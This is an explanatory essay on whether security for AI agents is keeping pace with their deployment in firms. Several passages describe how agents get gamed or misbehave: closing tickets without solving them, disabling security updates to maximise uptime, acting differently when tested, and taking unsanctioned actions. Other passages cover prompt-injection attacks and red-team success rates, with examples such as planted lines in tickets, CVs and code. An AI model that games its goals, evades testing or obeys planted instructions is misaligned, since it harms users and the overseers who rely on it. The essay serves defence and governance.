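# Is the security of AI agents behind their deployment, and who should raise the alarm inside organisations?

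## AI agents, the people who secure them, and what it means to lag

An AI agent is a system built on a language model that takes actions through tools, accounts or code as well as answering. A language model by itself only produces text, so someone who asks a chatbot how to cancel an order gets advice and then has to cancel it themselves, whereas an agent can cancel it for them. Engineers make this possible by attaching other components to the model. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Cyber Security Centre wrote with five other national cyber agencies, lists external tools, external data, a memory and a planning routine, and adds that some agents can start other agents to handle parts of a job. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) at NIST, the US standards institute, stress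 that agents work with limited human supervision. Their examples are everyday tasks such as managing calendars, drafting policy documents, analysing security data and deploying software.

All of these uses require giving agents access to something, so organisations face the old security problem of deciding who may access what, but with a new kind of user that works fast, at all hours, and in ways that nobody specified in advance. *Security lag* means that agents gain access and autonomy faster than an organisation gains the means to limit, monitor and stop them. People who argue over whether firms are lagging often mean different things by it, and the differences are easier to see with an example of a single agent.

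### One agent and what it can reach

A retailer might use an agent to handle customer support tickets. When a customer writes that she was charged twice, the agent reads the ticket, looks up her orders, searches the company's internal files for the refund rules, then writes and sends a reply. To do this, software passes the ticket to the model, the model's output names a tool, such as the order database, and the software runs the query and returns the result to the model. This loop repeats until the model produces a reply. The agent needs at least four permissions: to read the ticket queue, query customer records, search the document store and send mail in the company's name. A fifth permission, to issue refunds, would save staff more time, so someone will eventually ask for it.

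Much can go wrong without anyone intending harm. The model may state a refund rule that does not exist. The Australian Cyber Security Centre notes that developers typically train models to produce text that resembles what people rate highly, not to recognise when a question lies outside what they can answer reliably. A chatbot that invents a rule misinforms one reader, whereas the agent sends the rule out under the company's name, possibly with a refund. The file search might also return a document about another customer, and the agent might paste part of it into the reply. Badly chosen targets also cause errors. In the centre's example, an agent with the goal of maximising a system's uptime might switch off security updates because they require a reboot. Similarly, if managers score a support agent on how many tickets it closes, it could close tickets without solving them.

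Misuse occurs when people who are allowed to use an agent get it to do things they are not allowed to do themselves. For example, a temporary worker in the support team who cannot open billing records can ask the agent to open them. In a similar scenario from the Australian Cyber Security Centre, an insider from outside the IT group asks a patching agent with broad write access to install a security patch and also tidy up the firewall logs. The agent installs the patch and deletes the logs. Security engineers use the term "confused deputy" for a privileged program that a less privileged person can steer in this way.

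Outsiders are another risk. In the centre's scenario for a support-ticket agent, the organisation adds a scheduling component from another supplier without properly reviewing its privileges, and grants broad access once, at start-up. An attacker takes over the component. Because the agent still relies on the old permission decisions, the attacker can reach account functions that should have required a fresh check for every request, and then move to neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds. The scenario is hypothetical, and each failing in it (an unvetted supplier, standing access, no separation between systems) could occur in a firm that uses no language models. The attack peculiar to language models needs none of these failings, because the attacker can carry it out by submitting a ticket.

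### Prompt injection

Prompt injection means putting text in material an agent reads so that the agent treats the text as an instruction. A ticket might contain an ordinary complaint followed by a line telling the agent to add other customers' addresses to its answer. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* gives the example of a candidate who hides a sentence in his CV telling a recruiter's CV-scoring system to approve him for interview.

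David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, wrote the piece because he found that experienced colleagues were mistaking the problem for a familiar one, SQL injection. In that attack, someone types database commands into a field on a web page and the database runs them. Programmers can prevent this by sending the command and the user's text to the database separately, so that the database never runs the text. A language model has no such separation. It receives the developer's instructions and the customer's ticket as one run of text, and predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all of it. Filters, special training and markers around untrusted text lower the odds of a successful attack, but David C thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever fully fix the weakness.

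His advice is to assume that someone will fool the model and to limit the consequences. He passes on a rule from an online exchange between two developers, Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: while a model is processing text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. For the retailer, this would mean that an agent reading a stranger's ticket could see only what the stranger could see, which is her own orders and the public refund page. That would be much safer, but the agent could no longer search internal files, which was a good part of the reason for buying it.

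### Least privilege, agent identities and shadow AI

That advice is an instance of least privilege, the rule that a user or program gets only the access its task requires. The support agent might be allowed to see one customer's record only while that customer's ticket is open, reply only to the address on the ticket, and issue refunds only after a person approves them. The rule is fairly easy to follow for a payroll program, because programmers fixed its steps beforehand. Booth and colleagues leave open how to set least privilege for an agent when nobody can fully predict which actions it will need. Tight limits make the agent fail on unusual tickets, and the quickest fix is to loosen the limits.

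Asking a person to approve each doubtful step fills some of the gap. But NIST's *Back to the Future*, an article on agents and access by two of the institute's specialists, warns that people who get many requests develop consent fatigue and learn to click "allow" without thinking.

Limits also need to be attached to an agent identity, which is an account of the agent's own, with its own credentials and a recorded link to the person or team it works for. According to NIST, people commonly give the agent their own password instead, or a long-lived key that works for anyone who gets hold of it. If the support agent logs in as Priya from customer service, the log will show that Priya sent the wrong refund, and the organisation can't cut off the agent's access without cutting off hers too.

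Shadow AI means the AI tools and agents that people use at work without the knowledge or approval of IT or security staff, such as an agent that a salesman connects to his work mailbox. Even when a firm has approved a product, it may not know how many copies are running or what they can access. NIST points out that agents on employees' own machines, running under employees' own accounts, are hard to manage from a central list. Coding agents are the obvious example, and the firm may well be paying for their licences. The *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security guidance, reports that many developers run these agents with automatic approval switched on, so that the agent has the developer's full permissions and very little oversight.

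### Who decides what

Suppose the retailer's head of customer support wants the agent. As the business manager, she decides whether to deploy it, for which tasks and with what refund limit. For software that the firm sells, a product manager would have this role. She is normally also the *risk owner*, the named person who accepts a risk on the organisation's behalf and answers for the result.

That allocation follows a widely used scheme, the Three Lines Model of the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA). Managers who deliver products and services form the first line and remain responsible for managing the risks. Specialists in risk, compliance and information security form the second line, which advises, monitors and challenges the first. Internal audit is the third line. The IIA's *Statements of Position* replaced the older paper on the model in July 2026, but the accountant Mims (2026)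 reports in *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model* that the core structure did not change. Protecht, a risk-software vendor, summarises the model in *The Three Lines in 2026* by saying that the first line makes decisions, the second improves their quality, and the third gives assurance about the process.

Real job titles fit the scheme loosely. The IT chief, or chief information officer, typically decides which models and platforms the firm runs. The security chief, or chief information security officer (CISO), runs the security programme. For the support agent, that means setting the access and monitoring rules and checking that the agent meets them. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance described roughly this split to CIO Dive, adding that human resources might deal with staff who break the policy. Janet Worthington of the research firm Forrester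 told the same outlet that the security chief's job is becoming one of assurance, which involves knowing whether anyone can audit what the AI does and explaining the results to the board.

Risk and compliance staff decide how to rate the risk and which legal conditions apply; for a support agent, privacy law would be among the main ones. They can press the head of support hard, but they are still part of management, and the IIA says second-line roles are never fully independent of it, whatever their reporting lines. Internal audit is meant to be independent. It answers to the board and decides its own findings, but makes no management decisions. It also declines to vouch for activities that it runs or has recently run.

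A red team consists of staff or contractors who attack their own organisation's systems to find weaknesses before real attackers do. It might send the support agent fifty hostile tickets and write up the ones that worked. Someone else then decides whether to fix the weaknesses. The board sets the organisation's appetite for risk, oversees how management handles it, and hires and fires the head of internal audit, but it would seldom discuss a single support agent. Firms divide these responsibilities differently, and people disagree about which of these roles should answer for a warning that nobody acted on.

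### Four ways to be behind

A firm may have *unapplied controls*, protections that already exist but that it doesn't use for its agents, though it may well use them for its staff and ordinary software. The specialists at NIST emphasise this problem most. They describe early deployments as repeating mistakes that have troubled identity management for decades, and they note that firms can already issue short-lived, narrowly scoped credentials. Such a firm is short of the time, money or will to apply existing protections.

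*Missing controls* are a different problem, because a single firm cannot supply them through diligence. The clearest example is a complete defence against prompt injection. Official standards are a weaker example, because a firm can restrict an agent without waiting for them. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* is a project to adapt the institute's catalogue of security controls to AI. (A September 2026 executive order makes US agencies use "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence".) In October 2026 the project still listed its control sets for single agents and for groups of agents as proposals. *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a project at NIST's applied cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, was still soliciting comments. These delays are evidence that guidance is immature, more than that protection is impossible.

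*Unseen agents* are agents that run without the security staff's knowledge. They come from shadow AI and from approved tools on staff laptops. The Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends that firms keep a registry of agents and regularly compare it with the agents actually live. A firm that has never made this comparison does not know how far the two differ, and it cannot deliberately restrict or monitor agents it has not found.

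Finally, there are *rising losses* from stolen data, false payments, outages and cleanup. These can come years after the exposure. Researchers described SQL injection in the 1990s, and by David C's account the attacks peaked around 2010, when databases had become a core part of many websites and few of those sites had protected themselves. For much of that time, a site owner could have reported no losses. He fears a similar wave from prompt injection, though a single precedent is weak evidence of how long the delay would be this time. Counting losses also takes care, because an often-quoted kind of survey figure, such as the one from the identity company Okta that CIO Dive cites, combines security incidents with close calls.

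### A firm with 100 agents

An invented example shows how these can differ. A firm runs 100 agents. Its security team has 60 of them in an inventory, and 20 of those have no more access than their tasks require. The team doesn't know about the other 40, which have whatever access their users gave them. No agent has yet caused the firm any loss.

| | A year ago | Now |
|---|---|---|
| Agents running | 20 | 100 |
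| Agents in the inventory | 18 | 60 |
| Agents with restricted access | 10 | 20 |
| Known agents without restricted access | 8 | 40 |
| Unseen agents | 2 | 40 |
| Losses | none | none |

The firm is well behind on unseen agents and on unapplied controls, with 40 agents in each row, but it is not behind when measured by losses. The table cannot show missing controls. For example, any of the 20 restricted agents that reads mail from outsiders is still open to prompt injection, although an attacker would gain less from it. In a year, the security team doubled the number of restricted agents and more than tripled the inventory, but the gap still widened because the number of agents rose fivefold.

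The team will think its coverage is better than the table shows. It knows of only 60 of the 100 agents, and 20 of those are restricted, so it will report 33 per cent coverage when the true figure is 20 per cent. If it finds the missing 40, its reported coverage will fall to 20 per cent even though it knows more than before, and a board that watches only the percentage will think something has gone wrong.

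The clean record is weaker evidence of security than it seems. Suppose each of the 80 unrestricted agents has a 1 per cent chance of causing a serious loss in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that none does is 0.99 to the power of 80, or about 45 per cent, so nearly half of such firms would end the year without a serious loss. Agents that share a supplier or a component would tend to fail together, so for the same risk per agent, clean years would be more common and bad years worse.

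A firm can also be behind on losses alone. A second company might list and restrict every agent it has, yet go from two costly incidents a year to three as it grows from 40 agents to 100. Its losses, counted as incidents, would be up by half, but its incidents per 100 agents would have fallen from five to three. The counts are too small for either change to mean much.

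## The case that security is behind deployment

The case for a security lag starts from a weakness in language models and ends with a claim about the organisations that use them. It has four premises:

1. Language models cannot reliably tell instructions from data.
2. A useful agent needs private data, outside content and the power to act.
3. Firms grant their agents all three.
4. The means of limiting and watching agents grow more slowly than the agents' access.

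If all four hold, exposure outpaces protection. *Friendly Fire*, a brief from the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, puts this view most bluntly: "If you use an agent, there is likely a way to compromise that use." *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, from six government agencies, is milder, describing gaps in security tools and immature standards. One of those agencies, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), adds that an agent nobody can understand, monitor or contain "is not ready for deployment", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*.

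The four-step argument is a reconstruction, and not all of these people would accept every step. Nick Andersen, acting director of the US agency CISA, presented the six-agency guidance as support for American adoption of AI, according to MeriTalk.

### How often agents follow planted instructions

David C explains prompt injection by noting that a model receives instructions and data as one run of text, which is a reason to believe the first premise. OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that the problem may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder. But "cannot reliably" could mean anything from failing half the time to failing once in a million times, and the difference matters a great deal to a firm.

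*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) provides a good baseline for the models of 2025. It describes a three-week public contest that the security company Gray Swan ran with sponsorship from AI developers and the UK's AI Security Institute. The 464 contestants attacked 13 models in 41 scenarios, in which agents used business and household tools, wrote code or operated a computer through its screen. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and gave the user no sign of it. In one scenario, a user asks for urgent emails, and a successful attack makes the agent mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary.

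About 272,000 attempts produced 8,648 successes, or 3.2 per cent. The success rate ranged from 0.5 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Dziemian and colleagues call their results an upper bound on agents' vulnerability to single-turn attacks, because contestants could read the agent's conversation beforehand and knew which action to aim for. Those models are now old, but two findings are still relevant. Successes rose roughly in line with attempts, so the contestants showed no sign of running out of attacks that worked. More capable models were also only slightly more resistant, which gives little reason to expect general progress in AI to fix the problem by itself.

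Gray Swan has repeated the contest several times. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the developer Reflection, lists rounds up to August 2026, as well as a newer bounty for attacks on agents in the software that customers use. Gray Swan built a benchmark of 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks from the contests of early 2026, picking attacks that had worked on many models. The benchmark is therefore a harder test than the full set of contest attempts, many of which failed.

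Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, dated 1 September, contains the results. An attacker with one attempt succeeded against Fable 5.1 0.1 per cent of the time, and an attacker with 15 attempts 1.0 per cent of the time. With 15 attempts, the figure for the best model from another company, Gemini 3.7 Flash, was 9.2 per cent, and most of the others fell between 24 and 53 per cent. Gray Swan ran the tests, but Anthropic published the comparison, and the conditions differed somewhat between companies. Anthropic's models ran without their special protections against prompt injection, while the rivals ran on their public services, with whatever protections those include. (Anthropic released a successor, Fable 5.2, on 9 November.)

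These figures go out of date quickly. The Decoder reported that Claude Opus 5's rate after 15 attempts was 2.0 per cent when Anthropic released the model. In the September document, the same model's rate is 4.8 per cent. In between, Anthropic added nine scenarios and 670 attacks to the comparison and changed how it ran its models, so these changes may explain some of the rise. Still, a buyer relying on the first figure would have thought the model more than twice as resistant as the later figure suggested.

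A fixed list of attacks also understates what a patient attacker can do, so Gray Swan has an automated attacker, Shade, which learns from its failures. For the newest coding test, Gray Swan trained Shade on the 40 scenarios it would later attack and gave it 200 attempts at each. Anthropic reports the results with and without "probes", an extra safeguard that checks what a tool returns before the model acts on it.

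| Model (with extended reasoning) | Successful attempts, no probes | Successful attempts, with probes | Scenarios breached at least once, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 56.9% | 12.8% | 36 of 40 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 86.9% | 34.1% | 39 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 90.9% | 18.2% | 40 of 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 19.5% | 15.8% | 35 of 40 |

Anthropic calls this a highly permissive test because real attackers usually don't know the details of their target, and repeated attempts are more likely to be noticed. That caveat is fair, but an attacker can buy the same coding agent as everyone else and practise on it in private.

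The Fable 5.1 row includes answers from two models. Anthropic runs a separate filter to stop people using Fable 5.1 for hacking, and when the filter is triggered, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Opus 4.8 answered about 64 per cent of the requests in this test, including every one in which an attack succeeded. Fable 5.1 answered the other 2,826. This is not quite a fair comparison of the two models, because the filter chose which requests each one saw and may have sent the most dangerous ones to Opus 4.8. But the result does show that a safeguard against one danger can leave an agent more open to another, and that a firm may not be running the model it thinks it is.

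Results for agents that operate a computer through its screen have improved most. In February 2026, VentureBeat reported that attackers with 200 attempts breached Claude Opus 4.6 in 78.6 per cent of cases, and in 57.1 per cent with safeguards on. By September, Shade succeeded against Fable 5.1 in 2 of 14 scenarios and 2 of 2,800 attempts. The two tests may differ in detail, but the drop is large. In a web-browsing test of 110 scenarios, no attack succeeded against Fable 5.1 with Anthropic's full safeguards on. However, testers had developed those attacks against an older model, so the attacks were not tuned to beat the safeguards.

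The first premise is AI Now's claim that frontier models "cannot distinguish between untrusted data and safe instructions". This is out of date as a description of what models usually do, since the best of them ignore nearly all planted instructions. It is still true that nobody can rely on them to do so, because an attacker with time to practise got through in most of the coding scenarios. Even a low success rate can be useful to an attacker, who, as Anthropic points out, can send the same email to a thousand inboxes. At a rate of 0.1 per cent, about one agent in that thousand would follow the instructions in the email, which may be all the attacker needs.

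### What useful agents need, and what firms grant

Simon Willison, the developer whose rule about privileges David C passed on, uses the term "lethal trifecta" for an agent that reads untrusted text, can reach sensitive information and can send information out. Huang's *Coding Agent Security* applies the idea to agents that write software. Willison's third condition is narrower than the power to act in the second premise, because it concerns the theft of information. An agent that can delete records or pay invoices can do serious damage without leaking any information.

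Plenty of useful agents lack one of the three ingredients. The retailer in the earlier example could use an agent that only sorts tickets into queues. It would read strangers' text but would need no customer records and could not send mail, so at worst a hostile ticket would end up in the wrong queue. An agent that summarises the firm's own sales figures needs private data but no outside text. The second premise is false of these agents, but it holds for the ones that save the most labour, because answering tickets, handling a manager's inbox and fixing bugs reported from outside more or less consist of the three ingredients.

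The best evidence of whether firms really grant all three will come from surveys and incidents. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners write that organisations often grant permissions too broadly at the design stage. Their examples are a calendar bot that can see everyone's meetings and an email assistant that can write to any inbox. They give no figure for how often this happens. Huang compares five coding products and concludes that "broad, static, session-scoped credentials are the default everywhere", by which he means that an agent gets the same access for a one-line fix as for a change to a live system.

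A company that sells permission checks for agents sponsored Huang's article. Huang himself says the products differ somewhat. OpenAI's Codex, for example, cuts off network access after its set-up phase. A careful firm can also tighten the defaults. But the third premise does not depend on firms being reckless, because a busy team will often leave broad default access in place if narrowing it takes work.

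### The six-agency guidance

The fourth premise is about relative speed. The most authoritative evidence for it is the guidance that the six agencies released on 1 May 2026, according to CISA. Two of the agencies, CISA and the National Security Agency, are from the US, and the others are from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK. The agencies sort the risks into five categories.

*Privilege* risks arise when an agent has more access than its task requires, or when someone steals its identity. In the agencies' example, an attacker takes over a minor tool that a purchasing agent uses, and can then alter contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent took every action. *Design and configuration* risks come from decisions made at set-up, such as including the unvetted scheduling component in the support-ticket scenario. *Behaviour* risks include agents that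 reach a goal in a way nobody wanted, and agents that act differently when tested.

The last two categories concern groups of agents. *Structural* risks come from the connections between agents, as when one invents a fact, the next accepts it as true, and the error spreads. *Accountability* risks appear after something goes wrong. If one agent planned a payment, another looked up the details and a third sent the money, the firm may be unable to work out which of them caused the mistake. A security team that checks agents one at a time can miss both kinds of risk, and the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners consider it insufficient to analyse components separately.

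The agencies acknowledge that the means of monitoring agents are still poor. Agents can act faster than people can monitor them, their logs are long and repetitive, and the tools they call may operate outside what the firm monitors. Small changes of wording can alter the results of agent security tests, and the agencies think such weaknesses make it nearly impossible to validate an agent's security reliably. In August, the NCSC published further advice after several incidents in which AI models took actions nobody had sanctioned. The advice was interim, with formal guidance still to come, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*.

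This evidence shows that the controls are immature, but not that they are developing more slowly than access is expanding. Some have developed quickly. Probes cut the success rate of attacks on Fable 5.1 in the hardest coding test from 57 to 13 per cent, and Anthropic's coding product now combines them with a check on risky actions by default. The slow controls are those that each firm has to apply for itself, such as listing its agents, narrowing their permissions and deciding who may switch them off. The fourth premise is much more plausible for these than for defences that a supplier can ship to everyone at once.

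A firm's security can fall behind even as its models get safer, because its exposure also depends on how many agents it runs and what each can reach. Suppose, for illustration, that over a year a firm's agents become ten times harder to fool, but the firm runs five times as many and lets each move four times as much money. If each agent faces as many attacks as before, a tenth as many succeed per agent, but with five times the agents and four times the money at risk in each, the expected loss doubles.

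The agencies advise organisations to slow down. Until security practices, testing methods and standards mature, they want organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly and to plan for "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains". For the retailer, reversibility might mean holding each refund for a day so that a person can cancel it, and containment might mean capping the total the agent can refund in a day. Both would annoy some customers, but the agencies accept that kind of drawback. They also advise firms to extend an agent's access in stages, to require a person's approval for high-impact actions, and to let the system's designers or operators, never the agent, decide which actions those are. A firm should first ask whether it could simplify the task or drop it altogether.

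The agencies' strictest recommendation is to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Yet they begin the same document by saying that agents increasingly support mission-critical work in critical infrastructure and defence. If both statements are right, some organisations are already using agents where the agencies think they should not. This is probably the guidance's strongest support for the fourth premise, although the agencies do not say how many organisations do this.

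The agencies tell organisations to write legal responsibility and risk ownership into their policies, and to assign responsibility for errors clearly. The NCSC's own summary, which New Business reprinted, states more plainly that people remain accountable for the decision to deploy an agent, the access they gave it, the safeguards around it and the consequences of its actions. The NCSC says that before connecting an agent to real systems, a firm should settle who owns it, approves its access, monitors it, reviews incidents and can stop it. These people should have both the power and the incentive to intervene. Its August advice again asks for named individuals or groups, according to DIGIT. None of this guidance specifies which executive should hold which duty, so a firm could follow it fully and still give the authority to stop an agent to the manager who most wants to keep it running.

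### AI Now's advice against agents in sensitive settings

AI Now goes further than the agencies and advises organisations not to use agents at all in cyber defence, national security or critical infrastructure. It bases this advice on an experiment by two of its staff, Boyan Milanov and Heidy Khlaaf. They asked popular agents from Anthropic and OpenAI to check someone else's code for security problems, a use that suppliers often advertise. Text planted in the code led the agents to run an attacker's program on the user's own machine, despite the products' existing safeguards.

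The institute therefore recommends against any agent that reads untrusted data if the agent can also run arbitrary code or reach security-critical systems. It extends this rule to agents whose output informs safety-critical decisions or feeds an automated process that does not clean its input first. The rule would exclude most coding agents as developers now use them. The institute makes no exception for agents whose actions a human approves, because people under time pressure trust the machine too readily and suffer from the consent fatigue that NIST's specialists describe.

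A demonstration like this one proves that an attack is possible, but not how often it would work. AI Now also expects common mitigations to fail, whereas Anthropic's figures suggest that probes stop many attacks and miss some. Whether partial protection is enough depends on the setting. A support agent that goes wrong once in a thousand hostile tickets costs the retailer a few refunds. For an agent that controls a power station, one successful attack in a thousand could be intolerable, especially as the attacker chooses when to try and can keep trying. AI Now's advice is persuasive for systems like the power station, but it is harder to defend for all of cyber defence, which includes routine, reversible work such as sorting alerts.

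Australia's signals directorate, the parent body of the Australian Cyber Security Centre, accepts agents in cyber defence as long as organisations isolate them and increase their autonomy only as confidence grows, according to GovTech Review's *ASD urges care in the adoption of agentic AI for cyber defence*. The directorate and AI Now agree about the weakness in the models but disagree about whether restrictions around a model can make up for it. AI Now grants that limiting an agent's autonomy may give attackers fewer openings, but doubts that the people deploying it can ever fully solve a problem that lies in the model's design.

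### Whether a weak agent can do harm

The main objection to the argument is that an agent that can be fooled is harmless if it can do little. If the ticket-sorting agent obeys every planted instruction, the retailer loses a few minutes of staff time. On this view, the risk depends on the access a firm grants, which the firm controls completely, so the first premise hardly matters and the measurements of resistance concern the wrong thing. Security engineers have long handled untrusted software this way, by running it where it can't reach anything valuable.

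This is right about any single agent on the day someone sets it up, but access tends to widen because it makes the agent useful. The sorting agent works well, so the head of support asks for it to answer simple tickets too, which requires access to customer records and outgoing mail. Then staff notice that they spend their afternoons approving refunds the agent got right, and somebody proposes letting it issue small ones itself. Each request is reasonable and has a benefit the firm can measure, but the added risk is hard to see and may cause no harm for years. People then cite the lack of incidents as a reason to widen access again, a pattern close to what the sociologist Diane Vaughan called the normalisation of deviance.

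Even under the cautious advice, agents gain more access over time. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners recommend "phased deployment with progressively increasing access and autonomy", but they want firms to use continuous evaluation to decide when to expand an agent's scope, and to take access back after failures. They also recommend software that automatically restricts an agent's permissions when the agent behaves oddly, and a bar on agents changing their own privileges.

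The reply describes a pressure that firms can resist. Banks cap what a junior clerk may approve, however good the clerk's record is. If a firm limited its agents in the same way, the conclusion would not follow for that firm, even if its models were easy to fool. A firm could check whether it does this by keeping a dated list of every permission it has granted an agent, with the reason for each. Protection is keeping up with access if the reasons are mostly tests that the agent passed, but probably isn't if they are mostly that the agent had caused no trouble so far.

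## The case that security is keeping pace or holding deployment back

People who doubt that security is lagging make several claims. Some say security chiefs are already holding agents back. Others say that the agents in real use are far more restricted than adoption figures would suggest, or that ordinary security controls limit the damage even when someone manipulates the model. Still others accept that there is a lag but consider it a normal early stage of any new technology. These claims need separate evidence. Evidence that firms are hesitating, for instance, doesn't show that their controls work, because a firm with poor controls can avoid a lag by deploying very few agents.

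### Security chiefs who slow projects down

The most direct evidence of hesitation is a December 2025 survey of 250 senior security staff. Of these, 98 per cent said security and data concerns had slowed agent projects, added review steps or narrowed the projects' scope (Avner, 2026, *New Apono Report Reveals 98% of Cybersecurity Leaders Are Slowing Agentic AI*). Rom Carmel, the chief executive of Apono, concluded that security chiefs are "pressing the brakes" and that agents are not rapidly taking over company workflows.

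Of all respondents, 77 per cent reported moderate slowdowns or added scrutiny, and 21 per cent reported significant delays or reduced scope. One extra review meeting could put a firm in the larger group. Only 21 per cent felt prepared to manage attacks involving agents. A security chief who feels unprepared is right to slow down, but the delay then substitutes for controls the firm doesn't have. Apono, which sells access controls (Mitchell, 2026, *Security chiefs hit brakes on risky agentic AI roll-out*), gains from both findings, because a firm that has paused its agents for lack of such controls is a likely customer.

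AvePoint, a second vendor, reports larger numbers in *The State of AI 2026* (2026). It found that 86 per cent of organisations delayed agent rollouts because of data security and data management issues, by almost six months on average, and 37.9 per cent cancelled one. But in the report's list of steps firms took to reduce risk, the figure for delaying a rollout is 29.3 per cent. The two questions presumably differed, but the gap suggests that "delayed" is a loose term. Security was the most common reason for delay, at 71 per cent, but 69 per cent cited incorrect output and 66 per cent said their organisation did not see the value. Despite these delays, the share of work processes that included agents rose from 26.6 to 39.1 per cent in a year.

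The clearest cases of restraint are bans. In early 2026 many people began installing OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs commands and connects to its user's accounts. Slashdot's *OpenClaw Security Fears Lead Meta, Other AI Firms To Restrict Its Use*, quoting Wired, describes a start-up executive, Jason Grad, telling his 20 employees to keep it off company hardware and work-linked accounts. It also reports that a Meta executive told his team they could lose their jobs for putting it on their regular work laptops. The OECD's *OpenClaw AI Agent Faces Security Vulnerabilities and Corporate Bans* (2026) records flaws including a way to bypass the login. These cases show that managers can act quickly when a product looks dangerous and has no sponsor inside the firm, though it is harder to ban an agent that a department head has already paid for.

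Security teams can restrict only the agents they know about, which is the main weakness of the argument that security is holding deployment back. In AvePoint's survey, 21.1 per cent of organisations did not know whether staff were building agents with unapproved tools. Access to unapproved tools rose from 26.3 to 33.8 per cent in a year, while access to approved ones rose from 26.8 to 37.8 per cent.

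Slow approval may produce unseen agents. *AI tests the limits of enterprise security governance* (Markovic, 2026) summarises interviews that Amazon's cloud business, AWS, held with 154 executives. Some of their firms still use reviews designed for six-month IT programmes. When a two-week experiment has to wait a month for approval, some teams stop asking, and the policy ends up "pushing it underground". One executive estimated that shadow AI was ten times the scale of the unapproved software that IT chiefs used to chase. AWS sells the computing that many of these projects run on, so it has a reason to favour quick approval. But *87% say their AI controls need to work better* (Pogorelec, 2026), which covers a different survey, quotes a Canadian healthcare manager who gave a similar account from a user's perspective. The manager uploads company information to an AI app, understands the risk,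 and thinks that "blocking access doesn't work".

Whether strict approval backfires depends on how much riskier an unseen agent is than an approved one. Suppose staff want 100 agents. Under strict approval, the firm approves 20, staff run another 20 in secret, and 60 are never built. Under quick approval, the firm approves 70, staff run 5 in secret, and 25 are never built. Count the risk of each approved agent as 1. If an unseen agent is twice as risky, strict approval is safer, with a total risk of 60 against 80. If it is five times as risky, strict approval is worse, at 120 against 95. The two policies break even when an unseen agent is about 3.3 times as risky. These numbers are invented, and no survey seems to measure the real ratio, but a security chief who counts only the projects she has stopped overlooks the risk from agents that staff run in secret.

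### How tightly firms bound their working agents

Adoption figures show how many firms or people use agents, but little about what those agents can do. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 practitioners who build agents, from April to November 2025. Of those surveyed, 86 described a system in production or pilot use. Of the 60 in that group who answered the question on autonomy, 68 per cent said their agent takes at most ten steps before a person intervenes, and 47 per cent said fewer than five.

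Sixteen of the 20 interviewed teams fixed the sequence of tasks in advance. One agent that helps clinicians get insurance approval always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews medical necessity, then identifies risks. The model has some freedom within each stage but can't invent a new one. Another team's agent investigates faults in live systems and writes bug reports for engineers, but can't change the systems. Only one team let its agent explore freely, inside a sandbox, a sealed environment where mistakes do no harm. If most agents are like these, a firm with 100 of them may be less exposed than you might expect from the number.

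Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (early 2026) also supports this case. It covers a sample of nearly a million tool calls, each a single use of a tool by a customer's agent. About 80 per cent came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, and 73 per cent appeared to have a person involved in some way. Only 0.8 per cent appeared irreversible, though that is still about 8,000 calls. Anthropic used its model Claude to classify the calls, and manual checks found that Claude sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none, so the figures for oversight are probably too high.

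Step limits are also a poor measure of security. They restrict how far an agent can wander from its task, but a prompt injection may need only one step, such as sending an email. In Pan and colleagues' survey, 69 per cent of the deployed agents retrieved confidential data. The sample is not representative, because the researchers recruited largely through their own networks and events, and they ask readers not to treat the percentages as fixed estimates of how common each practice is.

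The teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed put quality and correctness ahead of security, and their security was mostly a by-product of designs such as read-only access. They kept agents on short tasks because agents made mistakes on long ones. As models make fewer mistakes, teams have less reason to keep tasks short, even if an attacker can still fool the models. A firm that limited its agents for reliability could therefore lift the limits without reconsidering the security risk.

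There are signs that human oversight is adapting as people gain experience with agents. Anthropic found that new users of its coding agent, Claude Code, let it run without any manual approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, compared with more than 40 per cent for people who had used it for around 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. Anthropic reads this as a move from approving each action to watching and stepping in, which is plausible for code that a developer can test before release. It is less reassuring for a support agent, because interrupting the agent can't recall an email it has already sent. Across Anthropic's customers, humans were involved in 87 per cent of tool calls on the simplest tasks but 67 per cent on complex ones.

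The best objection is survey evidence from autumn 2026, a year after Pan and colleagues finished. Zorz (2026), in *AI agent permissions are outrunning security*, reports that 70 per cent of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers now let AI take actions that would have needed a person's approval a year earlier. Roughly three in ten would let an agent change a live system without anyone checking its work. In the survey Pogorelec describes, of 3,600 managers at large companies, between 54 and 59 per cent said their AI could act within defined rules without routine review, or finish whole processes without approval. That range covers five kinds of AI, including chatbots and older process automation, not just agents.

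These results don't contradict the 2025 study. A manager can truthfully say the firm has dropped one approval step even if most of its agents are still tightly restricted, and "would have required approval" might mean something as minor as closing a duplicate ticket. But the results suggest that the tight limits found in 2025 may not last, so a firm shouldn't assume they describe its agents today.

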